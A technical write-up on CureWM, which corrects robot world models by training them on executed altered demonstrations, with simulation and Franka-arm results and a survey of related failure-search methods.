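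They began with released models, including Cosmos Policy, a single network that chooses actions, predicts future images and outputs a value. The value should be high for actions that will complete the task. On LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's task groups, the value averaged 0.603 for action sequences that succeed and 0.601 for those that fail. In a version for the ALOHA robot, reversing the whole action sequence or opening both grippers changed the value by less than 0.01.

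### From one demonstration to many outcomes

CureWM has five steps:

1. Take a successful demonstration and divide it into approach, grasp, carry and place.
2. Alter the commands from a chosen point onward, at several levels of severity. The alterations are the ones from *MiraBench*, such as a weak grip, and the commands before that point stay the same.
3. Run each altered sequence from the original starting scene, in simulation or on the robot, and record the images and the outcome.
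4. Keep the failures and also the runs that still succeeded. Drop a type of alteration if its failure rate falls as severity rises.
5. Add these recordings to the model's original training data and fine-tune the whole network with its original objective.

The third step is necessary because a developer can't reliably guess the outcomes. In the LIBERO-Goal test set, a weak grip at severity 0.4 caused no failures in 56 runs, but at severity 0.6 it caused 40. For training, 27 demonstrations produced 242 failure recordings and 580 success recordings, which the team added to 2,000 official recordings.

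### Why two actions from the same start teach more

A model trained on only one action sequence per scene can fit the outcomes without using the actions. If the same scene appears twice, once with actions that succeed and once with actions that fail, the model must use the actions to fit both outcomes.

Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that outputs a score $f(x, a)$ for scene $x$ and actions $a$, and converts it into a probability of success. If $\Delta = f(x, a^+) - f(x, a^-)$ is the difference between the scores for the successful and the failing actions, the training loss on the pair is at least

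$$2\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/2}\right)$$

A model that ignores the actions has $\Delta = 0$, so its loss on the pair can't go below $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. With $\Delta = 4$, the loss can fall to 0.25. The proof shows that a model can lower its loss on this data by using the actions, but not that a large video model trained with a different objective will learn to use them.

The team therefore compared two sources of failures. They ran the released policy 8,000 times on LIBERO-Goal and selected 140 of the 238 failures. They also selected 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number for each task. They trained one model on each set for 7,500 steps, adding the same 580 successful altered runs to both sets. The table gives the models' results on 484 held-out failures and the matching successes.

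| Failures added to the official data | Average value, successful actions | Average value, failing actions | Gap | Failures rated as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 | 79.3% |
| 140 policy failures | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 | 66.9% |
| 140 altered demonstrations | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 | 46.9% |

The policy failures lowered the values for good and bad actions almost equally. The altered demonstrations mostly lowered the values for bad ones.

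The shared start may not be the only reason. The test failures were themselves altered demonstrations, so they resembled one training set much more closely than the other. The two sets also differed in the timing and type of failure. Nobody has run the reverse test on a policy's own failures, which are what a failure search looks for.

### Gains and costs in simulation

The main experiment used all 822 altered recordings and 17,500 training steps. The next table compares CureWM with a model trained equally long on official data alone. A value above 0.5 counts as a predicted success. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve; random guessing would score 0.5.

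| Task group | Failures rated as successes (%) | Successes rated as failures (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.55 → 30.17 | 31.0 → 38.0 | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| Spatial | 64.03 → 47.68 | 36.3 → 35.0 | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| Object | 53.85 → 37.41 | 57.4 → 59.4 | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.51 → 2.51 | 99.1 → 99.4 | 0.483 → 0.493 |

The altered recordings came only from the Goal tasks. Some of the benefit carried over to the Spatial and Object tasks, but the model still did no better than chance on LIBERO-10.

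The 30.17% figure is also the best of four training runs, and the other three gave 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the official training data, so the test gives little evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

The rise in false alarms on the Goal tasks came mostly from wrist tilts. When the team tilted the wrist but the robot still succeeded, the share of runs rated as failures rose from 35.0% to 68.4%. When the team left either weak grips or early releases out of training, the model still improved somewhat on the omitted alteration. When the team left out wrist tilts, the model got slightly better at them on one set of failures and worse on another.

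The images matter more than the value for a failure search, but they improved less. On the first 231 test failures, the share whose value indicated success fell from 72.7% to 28.1%. The share whose predicted images looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%, so a tester who judges the video would see less improvement.

Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse when the same model serves as both policy and world model. In RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, training on altered grasps cut Cosmos Policy's success at opening drawers from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. This problem doesn't arise when the world model is separate from the policy under test.

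### Why lower optimism proves little

On LIBERO-10, Cosmos Policy predicts failure almost every time, so it rates only 2.51% of failures as successes but more than 99% of successes as failures.

Xu and colleagues also produced this kind of general pessimism deliberately, by labelling every altered run as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model looked better than CureWM on the failures used in training, rating 10.3% of them as successes against CureWM's 16.9%. But its average value for successful actions was only 0.147, and it rated 57.9% of held-out failures as successes, almost twice CureWM's share.

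A tester should therefore ask for both the share of real failures that the model shows as successes ($m$, as defined earlier) and the share of real successes that it shows as failures ($1 - r$), measured on the same kind of executed actions. The difference $r - m$ is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the same outcome. On LIBERO-Goal, CureWM raised this difference from −0.11 to 0.32.

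To estimate how much a search might gain from the correction, suppose a policy fails in 10% of runs and the LIBERO-Goal rates apply. Before the correction, about 7% of the reported failures would be real, which is worse than the 10% expected from picking runs at random. Afterwards, about 17% would be real, so about five out of six reports would still be false alarms.

### The test on a robot arm

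For the hardware test, the team used Ctrl-World and a Franka arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They recorded 40 scripted demonstrations and ran 140 altered versions of them on the arm, and 107 of those runs failed. The team held out ten demonstrations and their altered versions from training. CureWM trained on 90 failures, 24 altered runs that succeeded and 31 unaltered successes. The comparison model trained for the same number of steps, but only on the 31 unaltered successes.

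The team compared each prediction with recordings of the real failure and the original success, and counted it as success-like if it was closer to the success. Across two rounds of 15 real failures each, the comparison model made success-like predictions for 27 of the 30 failures, compared with 10 for the first CureWM model and 12 for a second, separately trained one.

A general bias toward predicting failure can't explain this result, because in all 30 pairs the first CureWM model's prediction for the successful actions scored closer to success than its prediction for the failing ones. The same was true of the comparison model in 20 pairs.

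Three people outside the team also judged predicted videos from the first round without seeing the real outcomes. For the 15 runs that had really failed, a majority saw success in 8 of the videos predicted by the model before correction and in none of those predicted by CureWM. For the five runs that had really succeeded, a majority saw success in three videos before correction and in all five afterwards. Five runs are too few to rule out frequent false alarms.

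In the second round, weak grips, early releases and carry slips, which all change the gripper commands, failed every time, while wrist tilts never did. A model could therefore do well by learning that odd gripper commands mean failure, without learning when a cup slips. CureWM also had 145 training recordings, while the comparison model had 31. Adding the 24 successful wrist tilts to the comparison model's data did not reduce its success-like predictions in the first round, but the amounts of data still differed.

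The correction also applied rather narrowly. Training on cup failures did not help when the team then adapted the model to picking up cubes, but training on cube failures did. Before the second round of cup tests, three of the four models predicted even successful runs too poorly to pass the team's quality check. All four then needed further training on ten new successful demonstrations. Testers will probably need to repeat this kind of adaptation.

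### Other sources of failures

Simulation can supply far more failures than a robot arm. Zhao and colleagues generated about 62,000 trajectories by shifting, rotating or mistiming grasps, and fine-tuned Cosmos 3 Nano on a selection of them, with extra weight on the areas around contact. In their test with two action sequences from one starting image, the error fell by 43%, to well below that of a frozen image. For objects absent from the fine-tuning data, position error fell by 35%. But the same method raised DreamDojo's object error from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels.

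Their experiments also support keeping the successful runs. Adding runs in which the gripper closed without securing the object reduced object error on such contacts by 18%, but a model trained only on successful holding did best on objects already in the gripper.

A robot can also collect failures without a person altering its commands. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model invent tasks for a robot arm, which then played with objects for up to eight hours unattended. They trained a world model on 30 hours of this play and compared its predictions with real trials of 18 policies, 20 trials each. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.88, and the mix of failure types also broadly matched for several policies. This comparison is closer to what a tester needs than replaying altered demonstrations, because the policies chose their own actions in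 the model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations remain.

Two of the methods mentioned earlier don't run the altered actions. *DreamTrue* generates videos of them and trains the model to avoid faults that a learned judge detects, which cut the share of test videos with visible interaction faults from 48% to 6%. Such a judge can reject a video in which a cup rises without being held, but it can't determine whether a weak grip would have held the cup. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* rewards both plausibility and following the commands, because rewarding plausibility alone tended to produce nearly static scenes or movements that contradicted the commands.

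When real runs are scarce, the choice of which to record matters. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to choose 300 new recordings for a world model used in planning. The measure was regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one. Choosing actions that the training data lacked gave a regret of 0.30, while choosing those where the model was most uncertain gave 0.38. Spreading the recordings over all actions gave 0.31, almost as good as the first rule, because nearly every action lacked data. This suggests that confidence maps alone are a poor guide to which runs to record, though the test involved pushing blocks in a simulator rather than searching for failures.

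### From a better model to a better search

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds a policy's real runs to its world model's training data. A tester could do the same after each round of hardware trials, and should include the runs where the robot succeeded although the video showed failure. Training on those runs can help correct the model's false alarms, which confirmed failures alone can't do. As in CureWM, the tester could also alter the commands from some of these runs and execute them from the same starting state.

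No published trial shows that correcting a world model with executed failures makes the next search produce a higher share of confirmed failures in new scenes. Xu and colleagues showed that a world model can learn to predict the results of altered actions on familiar tasks. They did not run a policy in closed loop inside the corrected video model, use edited scenes, or test whether the corrected model ranks policies better.

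To find out, a tester could search the same scenes, none of them used in the correction, with the old and the corrected model, then run a random sample of each model's apparent failures on the robot. If the share of confirmed failures rose from 30% to 50%, the tester would need about 93 scenes per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The tester should also run some apparent successes from each model, because a corrected model could raise its share of confirmed failures just by predicting fewer failures.
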